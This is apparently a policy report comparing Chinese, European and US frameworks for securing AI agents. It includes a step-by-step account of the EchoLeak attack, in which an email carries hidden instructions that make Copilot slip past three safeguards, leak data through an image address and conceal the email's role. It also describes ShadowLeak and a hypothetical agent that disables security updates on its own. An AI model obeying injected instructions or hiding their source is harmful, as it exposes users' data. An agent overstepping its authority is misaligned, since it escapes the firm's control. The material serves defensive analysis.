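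The guide divides the use of an agent into assessment, preparation, deployment, use and suspension. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) summarizes its main requirements. An agent must pass a security assessment before anyone uses it. The organisation must also harden the system before deployment, which usually means removing unneeded functions and disabling unsafe settings. Strict permission controls apply throughout the agent's life. When the organisation retires the agent, it must securely erase all the data.

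In the office example, the assessment should reveal the "lethal trifecta" from the first section. The firm could then remove the tools it doesn't need and restrict the agent to one folder. Erasing the agent's data at the end would also remove any false note that someone planted in its memory.

TC260's guide begins when someone is considering using an existing agent, whereas ETSI places most of its provisions under design and development. TC260's approach suits a program like OpenClaw, where the person installing it may have no contact with its developers. It is less useful for dealing with a fault in the model itself, which that person cannot repair.

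Sorting by stage has the usual problem that one attack can fall under several headings. An investigator could reasonably list the contract theft under assessment, deployment or use. This repetition does no harm in a checklist, because each stage gives the firm another chance to stop the attack.

USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guide as meant for both individuals and organisations, and places it within China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The guide is voluntary, although MLex uses the word "requires". A firm that ignores it might still break one of those laws, for instance by leaving customers' details on a retired agent.

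### Agents that deal with other agents

On 29 July 2026, TC260 opened a consultation on a second practice guide, which covers security when agents interact. The comment period again lasted about two weeks, closing on 12 August. Digital Policy Alert lists cloud providers, telecoms companies, e-commerce platforms and software providers among the businesses the guide concerns.

Controls on one agent may fail when it passes work to another. A firm might forbid the office agent to make payments but let it send invoices to the payment agent. If the payment agent accepts every message from the office agent, a stranger who fools the office agent can move money through the payment agent. A guide on interaction could tell firms how an agent should check who wrote an instruction and what that sender may request. OWASP lists this problem as ASI07.

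When a customer's agent negotiates with a shop's agent on an e-commerce platform, neither owner controls the other side, so the owners need a common method of identifying agents and recording their agreements. This is a stronger reason for a shared standard than the office case, where one firm owns both the office agent and the payment agent and could solve the problem alone by setting rules for both.

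### Four rules for an agent's data

A national standard on how agents process data would have more weight than a practice guide. Members of TC260's working group on data security discussed a proposal for one in spring 2026. SESEC did not list it among the mandatory projects, so it would probably become a recommended standard. The proposed standard rests on four principles. It would cover data from collection to deletion and apply to organisations that design, develop, deploy, operate or maintain agents.

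**Runtime validation** means checking an agent's actions while it works. Software would check each data retrieval, tool call and long-term memory entry to confirm that the agent is staying within its authority and using no more data than it needs. In the contract theft, such a check might flag the search for contracts, because the request was only to summarize the morning's mail. It would be less effective against a false note in the agent's memory, because the agent could have the authority to save a short note about a supplier even if the note was untrue.

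**Zero-trust boundaries** allow the agent to connect only to services on an approved list and to pass on only the minimum information. The travel site would receive the manager's dates and destination, but not the rest of the conversation, in which the manager mentioned a confidential merger. An attacker who broke into the site would then find little sensitive information.

**Penetrating control and data tracing** extend the rules for a document to everything the agent makes from it. A summary of a confidential contract and the numerical codes that let the agent search the contract by meaning would be as confidential as the contract itself. Otherwise, an agent barred from forwarding the contract might still forward a summary containing the price and the closing date.

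The principle is sensible but hard to implement. A model combines text from many places, and its output doesn't reliably show where each sentence came from, so the software around the model has to keep that record. CaMeL's interpreter does this for programs in a restricted language, but an agent with general access to a computer would be much harder to trace. A cautious system that gave every output the confidentiality level of its most confidential input would be easier to build, but the manager might find that ordinary replies needed special approval because the agent had read a contract that morning.

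**Scenario-based intervention** adds controls where mistakes could do the most damage. The proposal mentions critical infrastructure, state authorities and automated high-risk operations, and calls for checks by two people where necessary. Two people are harder to deceive than one if they look at the evidence separately, but when both read only the agent's account of a payment, the second check adds little protection against the misplaced trust that OWASP lists as ASI09.

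These principles concern the flow of data more than the cause of a failure. They would apply whether the agent sent the contracts out because of a stranger's email, a misaligned model or a careless setting. They are less useful when an agent does harm without moving any data, such as by turning off security updates.

The same working group discussed a proposed guideline on the personal information of people who use AI, including AI agents. It would let users choose a privacy mode that prevents long-term storage, and would require companies to ensure that deleted information no longer appears in the system's output. Meeting that requirement could be difficult for an agent whose notes contain summaries of summaries, which is another reason to trace data from its source.

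### The institutions behind the standards

The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the writing of Framework 3.0, and its data centre was one of the drafters. The administration also proposed the mandatory standard for agents and is in charge of it under its other name, the office of the central cyberspace commission.

The Cyberspace Administration, the national planning commission and the industry ministry also jointly issued the May 2026 policy opinions on agents. Their four principles are that agents should be safe and controllable, and that their development should be orderly, driven by innovation and guided by practical uses. 环球网 describes the opinions as China's first rules specifically for agents. The three bodies want stronger technical foundations and standards, and agents that are cheaper and easier to develop. They also want companies to guard against security risks and accept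 clear limits.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and preventing security risks the starting point and goal of its governance. This wording leaves unclear what should happen when a security rule would delay a product.

Technical work on AI takes place in Working Group 9, which TC260 set up at its meetings in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Its 89 members include the foreign companies named in the first section and the Chinese subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services and Fujifilm. At the first meeting, SESEC recorded eight proposals for new projects and five standards already in development. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports that by 18 July the group had held its third full meeting of the year, and standards for AI in six fields were about to go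 out for public comment.

Foreign members can follow the work early and raise problems, but their membership does not show how much influence they have. The three named drafters of the mandatory standard, led by the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, are all Chinese. The named drafters of TC260's January draft on AI applications were also Chinese. They included two state banks, Huawei, Alibaba's cloud company and ByteDance's cloud business, though the list ended with "and others".

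More rules are likely. On 4 December 2026, Legal Daily reported that the central cyberspace commission had recently issued a five-year plan for digital development. The plan calls for better assessment and official filing of new kinds of AI, including agents. China already has a filing system for generative AI, which mainly concerns content. If the authorities extend filing to agents, companies may need to give regulators evidence of security even before the mandatory standard is ready.

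### The planned mandatory standard

On 27 June 2026, the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准委) approved a project to develop a mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (plan number 20263116-Q-252). Its 18-month schedule is the longest of the 29 mandatory projects in the same notice.

SESEC's account of the April proposal lists the topics the standard would cover. TC260 does not appear to have published a draft by early December, so the examples in the table only illustrate what each topic might mean for an office agent.

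| Topic | Possible meaning for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | The mail server can distinguish the agent from the manager |
| System permissions | The agent can open only the folders it needs |
| Tool calls | The agent can use an approved travel site, but cannot add a new tool by itself |
| Collection and use of data | The agent does not keep contracts that it only had to summarize |
| Human intervention in high-risk operations | A person approves each payment |
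| Protection of inputs and outputs | Software screens incoming mail and outgoing messages |
| Logs and monitoring | The firm can see which files the agent opened and where it sent them |
| Blocking and emergency shutdown | The firm can stop the agent in the middle of a task |

Most of these topics concern the system around the model. This is useful because a company can guarantee that its agent has a stop button and keeps logs, but it can't guarantee that its model will resist prompt injection.

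The standard would apply from design to maintenance and would cover manufacturers, developers and operators. Its scope includes agents that can use system or local tools to carry out a user's wishes, whether they run on phones, computers, wearable devices or in the cloud. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a report in the telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报, describes the focus as products and services for the public. The standard would therefore clearly cover an assistant that a phone maker installs on every handset, but it might not cover an agent that a firm builds for its own staff.

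Responsibility is harder to assign for open-source agents. A volunteer who publishes free code may not be selling a product, and the person who installs it may be its only user. A cloud company that offers a one-click version looks more like a provider. The final text will have to specify who is responsible for these agents, or the standard could fail to cover the program that did much to draw the authorities' attention to agents.

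### The case for a binding standard

The main argument for the standard is that the risk has moved from the content AI generates to the actions it takes. 人民邮电报 lists leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention as practical threats. The last resembles misalignment. The newspaper argues that a mandatory standard would turn general safety principles into requirements that laboratories can test, and give regulators one legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation.

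Buyers may need that help. Most businesses cannot build their own defences for agents, and suppliers often still sell firewalls and detection tools that do not meet their needs, according to 经济日报, *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), a newspaper report on a security conference. A firm that cannot judge an agent's security might choose the cheapest agent. A binding minimum standard would stop suppliers from competing by leaving out basic protections.

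At the conference, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, argued that agents can spread a single fault quickly across networks and industries. Zhao also said it is unsettled who is responsible when an agent signs a contract or exceeds its authority. Zhao proposed managing high-risk agents by grade and defining the duties of developers, deployers and operators. The proposal supports clearer rules, though a graded system might apply binding requirements only to the most dangerous agents.

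Some supporters have an interest in the outcome. The conference chair, Zhou Hongyi, founded the security company 360, which could sell more products under stricter rules. 人民邮电报 devotes much of its report to China Mobile's expertise and presents the standard partly as a way for China to influence international rules. It calls the project the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security, although only the plan exists so far. China Mobile has also been developing tests, and *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, by four of its staff (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), proposed 55 measures in July. These interests are a reason to examine the draft requirements closely when they appear, though they do not make the supporters' arguments wrong.

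### Objections inside the committee

The first objection SESEC recorded in April was that "intelligent agent" had no clear definition. The government published a definition a month later, but it does not fully answer the objection because it requires an agent to have memory. The proposed standard's scope depends on whether a product can use tools to carry out operations, and does not mention memory. A phone assistant that books taxis but remembers nothing between requests would be within that scope, but arguably would not be an agent under the government's definition.

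A vague definition does little harm in a practice guide, since a firm that is unsure can follow the advice anyway. Under a mandatory standard, a company must know whether its product counts as an agent before deciding whether to redesign it. If the definition is read strictly, the company might be tempted to remove one feature, such as memory, to escape the rules.

The second objection was that the technology is immature. In December the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu still wrote in Legal Daily that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labour had not settled, but did not conclude that the authorities should leave agents alone. Waiting is also risky, because an agent can search for weaknesses, try passwords and write deceptive emails nonstop, while defenders still depend on people.

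This objection is more serious for specific requirements than for general ones. A requirement that the operator be able to stop the agent would probably still make sense if the technology changed. But a rule naming a particular prompt-injection filter could soon be useless, and might even discourage companies from adopting something better.

Some members also worried that introducing binding rules too early would hold back innovation. A large company such as China Mobile can pay for tests and legal advice more easily than a start-up. Supporters reply that the standard will set only a minimum and leave reasonable room for new products. Nobody can judge that claim without a draft, because the cost of complying depends on how much testing the standard requires and how often a company must repeat it after an update.

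Mandatory standards can also last a long time. Several projects in 国家标准委's notice will replace standards from 2003 to 2008, including a 2003 standard for planing machines. Woodworking machines change slowly, so an old standard may still work well enough. But TC260 has rewritten its AI framework every year since 2024, and gave agents their own appendix only in the third edition. If the mandatory standard is as detailed as the practice guides, it will need revision far more often than the planing machine standard did.

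## One attack under every scheme: where the categories match

The theft of the office firm's contracts is invented, but a real flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), made a similar theft possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and files. The schemes can all classify EchoLeak, but they describe it in very different terms.

### How EchoLeak worked

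*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the case to January 2025, when researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. EchoLeak is therefore an incident only in the loose sense that researchers showed the attack would work.

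The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant text and added the email to the model's input, next to internal documents. Instructions in the email made the model put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's program automatically requested that address, as it would to load a picture, sending the details to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

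Microsoft had three safeguards against such an attack: a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved websites from which Copilot could load content. The attack got past all three, the last by using an approved Microsoft service as a relay. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee could not tell from the answer where the instructions came from.

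Copilot could not send email on its own, unlike the office agent in the first section. It could do little more than search and write an answer, which makes it a borderline case of an agent. In Sotiropoulos's version, Copilot sends out earlier attachments, which involves more agency than the flaw Aim Security found.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both assessments list the attack as requiring no login and no action by the user.

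### Several OWASP entries, one NIST attack class

Reddy and Gujral divide EchoLeak into six steps and match each to an entry in OWASP's 2023 list for LLM applications. The table's last column gives the code of the same or nearest entry in the 2026 edition.

| Step | Entry in the 2023 list | Code in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses the instructions in the email | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 |
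| Copilot combines the email with internal material | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM03 |
| The answer includes an outside link | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM10 |
| The answer includes an image address, which can load by itself | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 |
| An approved Microsoft service relays the request | LLM02 and LLM06 | LLM10 and LLM02 |
| Copilot hides the role of the email | LLM09 Overreliance | LLM07 (Misinformation) |

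EchoLeak thus falls under five entries. Excessive Agency is the weakest match, because Copilot did little more than its job of searching and answering. OWASP's reuse of codes is especially confusing here, because both meanings of LLM02 (unsafe output in 2023, leaked information in 2026) fit the attack.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues put EchoLeak under Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) on OWASP's agentic list. It arguably fits two more entries. Sotiropoulos notes that Copilot leaked the data with the victim's own permissions, which suggests Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). Sotiropoulos also defines Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) broadly enough to include false material in the text a model is currently working on, so EchoLeak qualifies under that definition even though nothing stayed in Copilot's memory. Tool Misuse (ASI02) fits the contract theft better than it fits EchoLeak, because Copilot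 had no mail tool to misuse.

Under NIST's 2025 taxonomy, EchoLeak falls in a single class, indirect prompt injection, and the attacker's goal is a privacy compromise. The attacker's access is resource control, because an outsider could send mail to the firm but could not query its Copilot. The attacker's knowledge is harder to classify, because a simple theft needs only a guess that an AI system reads the mail, but EchoLeak required a good understanding of Microsoft's filters. Aim Security presumably gained that understanding by experimenting, which would still count as black-box knowledge.

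NIST's count changes if you count controls. Reddy and Gujral also match the six steps to SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue. They name at least eight controls, ranging from spam protection to limits on what may leave the network.

### Duties in Europe, permissions and data in China

ETSI's EN 304 223 did not exist when Aim Security found the flaw, but at least eight of its provisions would apply to a similar one today. Under ETSI's rules, developers and operators must:

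- design the system to withstand attacks (5.1.2-2)
- check and clean its data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1)
- grant it only the permissions it needs (5.1.2-6)
- secure access to models and data (5.2.2-1)
- protect sensitive data from unauthorised access (5.2.1-4)

The developer must also test the product before release (5.2.5-1) and supply patches where possible (5.4.1-1), and the operator must keep logs (5.4.2-1).

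EchoLeak would not prove a breach of these duties, since Microsoft had built in several safeguards and supplied a fix. The duty to clean inputs fits awkwardly because ETSI ties it to the model's design and revision, while the harmful email arrives when the product is already in use. Reddy and Gujral add that nobody can clean ordinary language as strictly as the input to a form field that expects a number or a date.

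A firm's own logs might not show this kind of theft either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the transfer might never appear in logs from the victim's browser or computer.

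Article 15(5) of the AI Act would probably not cover an ordinary office assistant, since it applies only to high-risk systems and only from December 2027 at the earliest. If a firm used a similar assistant to screen job applicants, EchoLeak would clearly be an outsider's attempt to alter the system's output. Model evasion is the closest match among the five attacks and weaknesses the article lists, as it is for the contract theft.

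TC260's framework would divide EchoLeak between an inherent risk (the model's confusion) and an application risk (the leak). Its more practical documents would treat EchoLeak as a problem of permissions or leaked data. For example, an assessor following the practice guide would ask whether Copilot needed to read everything the employee could read. TC260's working group has also discussed a standard that would let agents connect only to approved services. That rule alone would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left through an approved service. The same proposal would also let agents pass on only the minimum information, which might have stopped the attack if software had enforced this rule on the image address.

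### Set relations between categories

In NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), a plain crosswalk records only that two entries are related. NIST also offers a more exact method, borrowed from set theory. Category A can be:

- **equal** to category B
- a **subset** of B, if B contains everything in A and more
- a **superset** of B, if A contains everything in B and more
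- **intersecting** with B, if they overlap but each has something that the other lacks
- **unrelated** to B

Whoever makes the comparison must also say whether it covers the entries' wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. NIST gives the example of two almost identical rules on logins, one for "users" and the other for "individuals". The rules intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use those words for the same people.

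OWASP's Prompt Injection entry includes both NIST's indirect prompt injection and instructions that an attacker types directly into the system, which NIST lists as a separate class. A firm that has tested only for indirect prompt injection has therefore tested for only part of OWASP's entry.

OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack overlaps with the same NIST class, and EchoLeak fits both. But typing a new goal directly into an agent is an attack only under OWASP's entry. If a document makes a simple summarizing program give a false summary, the attack fits only NIST's class, because the program is not an agent.

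Both categories in the third pair are called data poisoning. ETSI's is limited to training data and is a subset of the CEN-CENELEC draft's, so a test for ETSI's version could miss attacks that count under the draft.

NIST recommends this method mainly for documents in which most entries are equal or nested, such as two editions of one standard. It suits agent threats less well, because entries from lists with different sorting rules tend to intersect. A firm that sees "intersects with" knows that some of its work will carry over, but not which part.

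The method is also unsuited to comparing an attack with a duty. A limit on permissions is not a kind of prompt injection, so neither can be a subset of the other. NIST has a separate style, supportive mapping, for cases where one entry helps achieve another. For example, limiting Copilot's permissions supports ETSI's duty to protect sensitive data.

### Six threat families compared

In the following table, "own" means the scheme has a category or provision mainly about that family. "Inside" means a broader category covers at least the main cases, and "absent" means no more than general duties apply. An asterisk marks a draft, plan or proposal from TC260. The whole CEN-CENELEC column, which stands for Article 15(5), also comes from a draft.

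| Threat family | OWASP agentic list | NIST taxonomy, 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | TC260 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking through data | Own (Goal Hijack) | Own (indirect prompt injection) | Inside (adversarial attacks) | Inside (threats to generative AI) | Inside (protection of inputs and outputs)* |
| Tool and permission abuse | Own (Tool Misuse) | Inside (compromising connected resources) | Own (permissions) | Absent | Own (permission controls) |
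| Identity | Own (Identity and Privilege Abuse) | Absent | Inside (access control) | Absent | Own (identity)* |
| Memory poisoning | Own (Memory and Context Poisoning) | Inside (indirect prompt injection) | Inside (adversarial attacks) | Inside (data poisoning) | Inside (runtime validation)* |
| Supply chain | Own (Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) | Own (supply chain attacks) | Own (Principle 7) | Inside (model poisoning) | Inside (inherent risks) |
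| Agent-to-agent attacks | Own (Insecure Inter-Agent Communication) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Own (guide on interaction)* |

The schemes match most closely on the supply chain and hijacking through data, which all five cover somewhere. They differ most on attacks between agents. Four of the five cover memory poisoning only within another category, a different one in each scheme.

### Attacks between agents

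Dates explain much of the gap in the last row. NIST published its taxonomy in March 2025, and ETSI's provisions go back to a British code from January of that year. In April 2025, Google introduced A2A, a set of rules that lets one agent pass tasks to another. OWASP and TC260 wrote about agents after such systems had become more common. NIST's draft successor of November 2026 adds an index of attacks on agents, so NIST's entry may change from "absent".

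In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard studied A2A and three other protocols in detail. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and ANP lets them prove their identities without a central authority. The team identified twelve risks that come from the protocols themselves and assessed their likelihood and impact when a component is created, when it runs and when it is updated.

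Some of these risks come from the protocol's assumptions. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and includes no explicit threat model. If the office agent and the payment agent used such a protocol and a stranger took control of one, the other would still trust it.

In an experiment on MCP, the team connected several servers that offered tools. MCP does not require a check that ties each tool to its provider's identity, so an agent may run a tool from the wrong provider. The team measured how often this happened under several rules for choosing between tools. This failure could go under identity, supply chain or tool abuse in the table above, although an engineer would treat it as a single missing check.

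### Memory and identity

Which cases count as memory poisoning depends on the category a scheme puts it in. Suppose a stranger's email states that a supplier has a new bank account, and the office agent saves this to its notes. The email contains a false fact but no instruction, so by a strict reading it is not a prompt injection and falls outside NIST's class. It would probably count as data poisoning in the CEN-CENELEC draft but not in ETSI's standard, where a generous assessor could still call it an adversarial attack.

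ETSI's narrower definition made more sense when developers changed a model's behaviour mainly by training it. Sotiropoulos says the industry is pushing to adapt agents through memory instead. This moves risks from controlled training into everyday use, where a stranger's email can reach the agent.

In the identity row, "absent" means that the document has no matching category, though the body that wrote it may cover the subject elsewhere. NIST's taxonomy has no category for an agent that shares its owner's login, but NIST has a project on agent identity. The CEN-CENELEC draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, which may include accounts and logins, to other standards.

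### Published comparisons

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) includes a table comparing the coverage of Cisco's own framework with that of others, including the best-known schemes from the United States. Cisco sells security products. The table compares the frameworks on seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, life cycle, agents and tools, different types of media, supply chain, and unified integration.

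| Scheme | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| NIST's taxonomy | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cisco's framework | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco's perfect score is not surprising, because several of the dimensions are also design principles of its framework. OWASP's "partial" for the supply chain is debatable, because both of its Top 10 lists have an entry for it. Its "no" for different types of media is out of date, since the 2026 LLM list covers instructions in images and audio. The table omits ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and TC260, so it doesn't help compare regions.

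In Cisco's framework, which is still useful for its detail, Chang and colleagues list 19 attacker aims, 40 techniques and 112 narrower subtechniques. They file each technique under one aim, although they acknowledge that a technique often serves several. NIST repeats a technique under each aim it serves. Cisco's method makes techniques easier to count, while NIST's shows more fully what an attack like EchoLeak could do.

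Anbiaee and colleagues also compare their study with 18 earlier ones, none of which, by their account, had rated the risks of any of the four protocols. Their own study, like Cisco's framework, gets full marks in every column. Authors naturally choose columns that show what is new in their work, so such a table is better read as a description of their aims than as a ranking.

The broadest crosswalk is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act, MITRE ATLAS and several others from NIST and ISO. An earlier version, from April, covered neither ETSI's standard nor any Chinese document, according to the project description *genai security crosswalk*. A company selling agents in all three regions would have had to map those documents itself.

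A crosswalk is more informative when it records what doesn't match. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, compares the agentic list in both directions with AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. It gives the maintainers of AIUC-1 eight priority areas where they may need to add or broaden requirements, including agent identity, containment of running agents and proof of where components came from.

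### Why a count of categories misleads

OWASP's agentic list has a separate category for each of the six threat families, partly because all six are attacks on agents, which the list was written to cover. If the table included membership inference, an attack on the privacy of training data, NIST would have a separate category for it and the agentic list would not. ETSI would also do better in a table of who must warn users or supply patches.

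The size of the categories also distorts the count. EchoLeak falls under five entries on OWASP's 2023 list and one NIST class, but OWASP does not offer five times as much protection. Even if its advice stays the same, a body can raise its count by splitting a category in two or lower it by merging entries, as OWASP did when it made model theft part of Unbounded Consumption.

A scheme can lead to a strong defence against prompt injection without giving it a separate category, and a separate category does not guarantee detailed advice. ETSI's provision on permissions never mentions prompt injection, yet a firm that followed it closely would greatly reduce what an attacker could steal by emailing its AI agent. The CEN-CENELEC draft names prompt injection but appears to cover all threats to generative AI in about a page.

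The marks also involve judgment. The table above treats agent-to-agent attacks as absent from ETSI's standard because no provision requires an agent to check who sent a message. Another assessor could argue that a forged message is a "specially crafted input", the phrase in ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, and change the mark to "inside". Two careful assessors could therefore reach different totals from the same text.

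Even a justified tick in a coverage table shows only that someone has thought of the problem. Microsoft had safeguards in Copilot against injected instructions, outside links and untrusted websites, so Copilot would have scored well on such a table in January 2025, but Aim Security got past all three safeguards that month.

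## What counts as a security threat, and what that shows about priorities

The six threat families in the previous section are all attacks on agents, and few people would dispute that they are security threats. The schemes differ more over whether to count four other cases: harmful or forbidden output, an agent that does damage without an attacker, an agent whose user turns it against other people, and a model that a rival copies using the model's answers. These differences are weak evidence of what each region cares about.

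### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually use "security" for protection against deliberate attacks and "safety" for protection against accidents and other unintended harm. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so translators have to choose between the two English words.

In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended standard for generative AI services (GB/T 45654-2025). The standard's own English title uses the phrase "basic security requirements". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Chinese phrase as "basic safety requirements" because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than sabotage.

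German *Sicherheit*, like Chinese *anquan*, means both safety and security, so the word alone is weak evidence about policy. But the double meaning does affect what a committee can comfortably publish. TC260 can include defamation and discrimination in a standard on *anquan*, while an English reader may be surprised to find them in a document called "Cybersecurity Technology".

The ambiguity also makes agreement look closer than it is. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose English version referred to "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took the pledge as a sign of consensus on catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the 17 also contributed to standards in which *anquan* includes loyalty to the Party's political line. Both readings could be right, since a company can worry about losing control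 of a model and also filter its political output.

### The 31 content risks of GB/T 45654-2025

GB/T 45654 took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate content for the public, primarily those that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. One appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and another suggests how many keywords and test questions a company needs for each risk.

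| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | At least 200 | At least 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | At least 100 | At least 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | No minimum | At least 20 |
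| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | No minimum | At least 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers | No minimum | At least 20 |

Companies must check samples from each source of training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means it falls under one of the first 29 risks. At least 90% of the finished model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. Companies must also screen what users type and keep staff to monitor the service.

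The full keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly, and the test bank should have at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly. Companies also need two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't comply simply by making its model avoid politics.

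The list looks more political by some measures than by others. The core-values group comes first and has twice as many keywords per risk as the discrimination group, but both have the same minimum number of test questions per risk. Three of the eight core-values risks directly concern the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Most of the others, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, would be familiar to content moderators in any country.

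However, the wording is broad, and its effect depends on how assessors interpret it. China Media Project examined sample questions that a key body in the drafting process had helped write. The questions treat Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity", and academic research or public art as possible terrorism or extremism.

Attacks on the model take up much less of the standard. Companies must look for backdoors, fix vulnerabilities in their software, and monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft, but the standard sets no quota of test questions for any of these.

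### Harmful output in the other schemes

NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes harmful output only indirectly. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev defines misuse as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has imposed, such as those against output that could hurt others. A chatbot that defames somebody in reply to an innocent question fails the Chinese standard, but nobody has attacked it in NIST's sense. Because NIST's definition covers any technical restriction the owner imposes, tricking a Chinese chatbot into discussing a banned political subject would also count as misuse.

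NIST lists violent, hateful and obscene content among the risks of generative AI in a separate document, the Generative AI Profile, which accompanies its general framework for managing AI risk. OWASP has an entry for false output, called Misinformation, but none specifically for offensive or illegal output. ETSI's EN 304 223 has no list of forbidden content, and the EU regulates illegal content online mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

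### Damage without an attacker

The first section's example was an agent that turns off security updates to maximise uptime. NIST's 2025 taxonomy leaves such cases out, but its January 2026 request for information and the October practices on control incidents include them. OWASP lists them under Rogue Agents and Excessive Agency, and TC260's framework also covers them.

One argument for calling this a security problem compares the agent to an insider. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, made this comparison in its reply to NIST. A misaligned agent, like a disloyal employee, has a valid login and knows where the files are. Companies already protect themselves against insiders with measures such as narrow permissions, logs and a second signature on large payments, which work without anyone knowing the insider's motives.

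The Frontier Model Forum also mentions insider threats and counts accidental harm from misaligned actions as part of agent security. It focuses on attacks in its brief but notes that many of the same controls could also help with accidental harm.

The comparison is less useful for finding the cause. An investigator who suspects an employee looks for a grudge or a bribe, but the uptime agent did what its instructions literally rewarded. The remedy may be a better instruction or different training, which a security team may not be able to provide. "Security" could also come to mean everything that can go wrong with an agent, which would make the team responsible for ordinary quality control.

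The CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft largely leaves out malfunctioning agents because it covers attacks by third parties. Article 15 of the AI Act deals with errors and faults in a separate paragraph on robustness, so an engineer who reads only the draft might wrongly conclude that European rules don't cover them.

### An agent as its user's weapon

Suppose a criminal uses an agent to break into the office firm's network. The agent is doing what its user wants, and the victim is someone else. NIST left this kind of misuse out of its January request and covers it in AI 800-1, its draft guidelines for developers on managing the misuse of powerful models. The Frontier Model Forum likewise limits agent security to cases where people deploy agents for benign purposes. None of the ten entries on OWASP's agentic list is about a user who sets out to attack others.

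Under NIST's taxonomy, a criminal who uses an agent for a break-in commits a misuse violation only if they evade restrictions set by the agent's owner. Persuading a commercial agent that the break-in is an authorised test therefore counts, but downloading an open model with no restrictions does not, even though the damage to the victim could be identical.

TC260's framework can cover both, because its application risks include harm from the way people use AI. GB/T 45654 has a narrower measure against users. It requires a company to announce that it will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content.

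The American separation has a practical reason. A firm deploying an office agent can limit that agent's permissions, but it can't stop a stranger from using another agent to carry out an attack. Stopping that depends on the developer, who can close accounts and train a model to refuse, or on the victim's ordinary network security.

The two subjects still overlap when an attacker hijacks an agent and uses it against a third party, so guidance on only one of them would miss part of such an incident. For example, if a stranger's email makes the office agent attack the travel site, the firm has suffered agent hijacking, while the travel site faces an ordinary cyberattack by an agent.

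### Copying a model through its outputs

In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to somebody else's model without permission.

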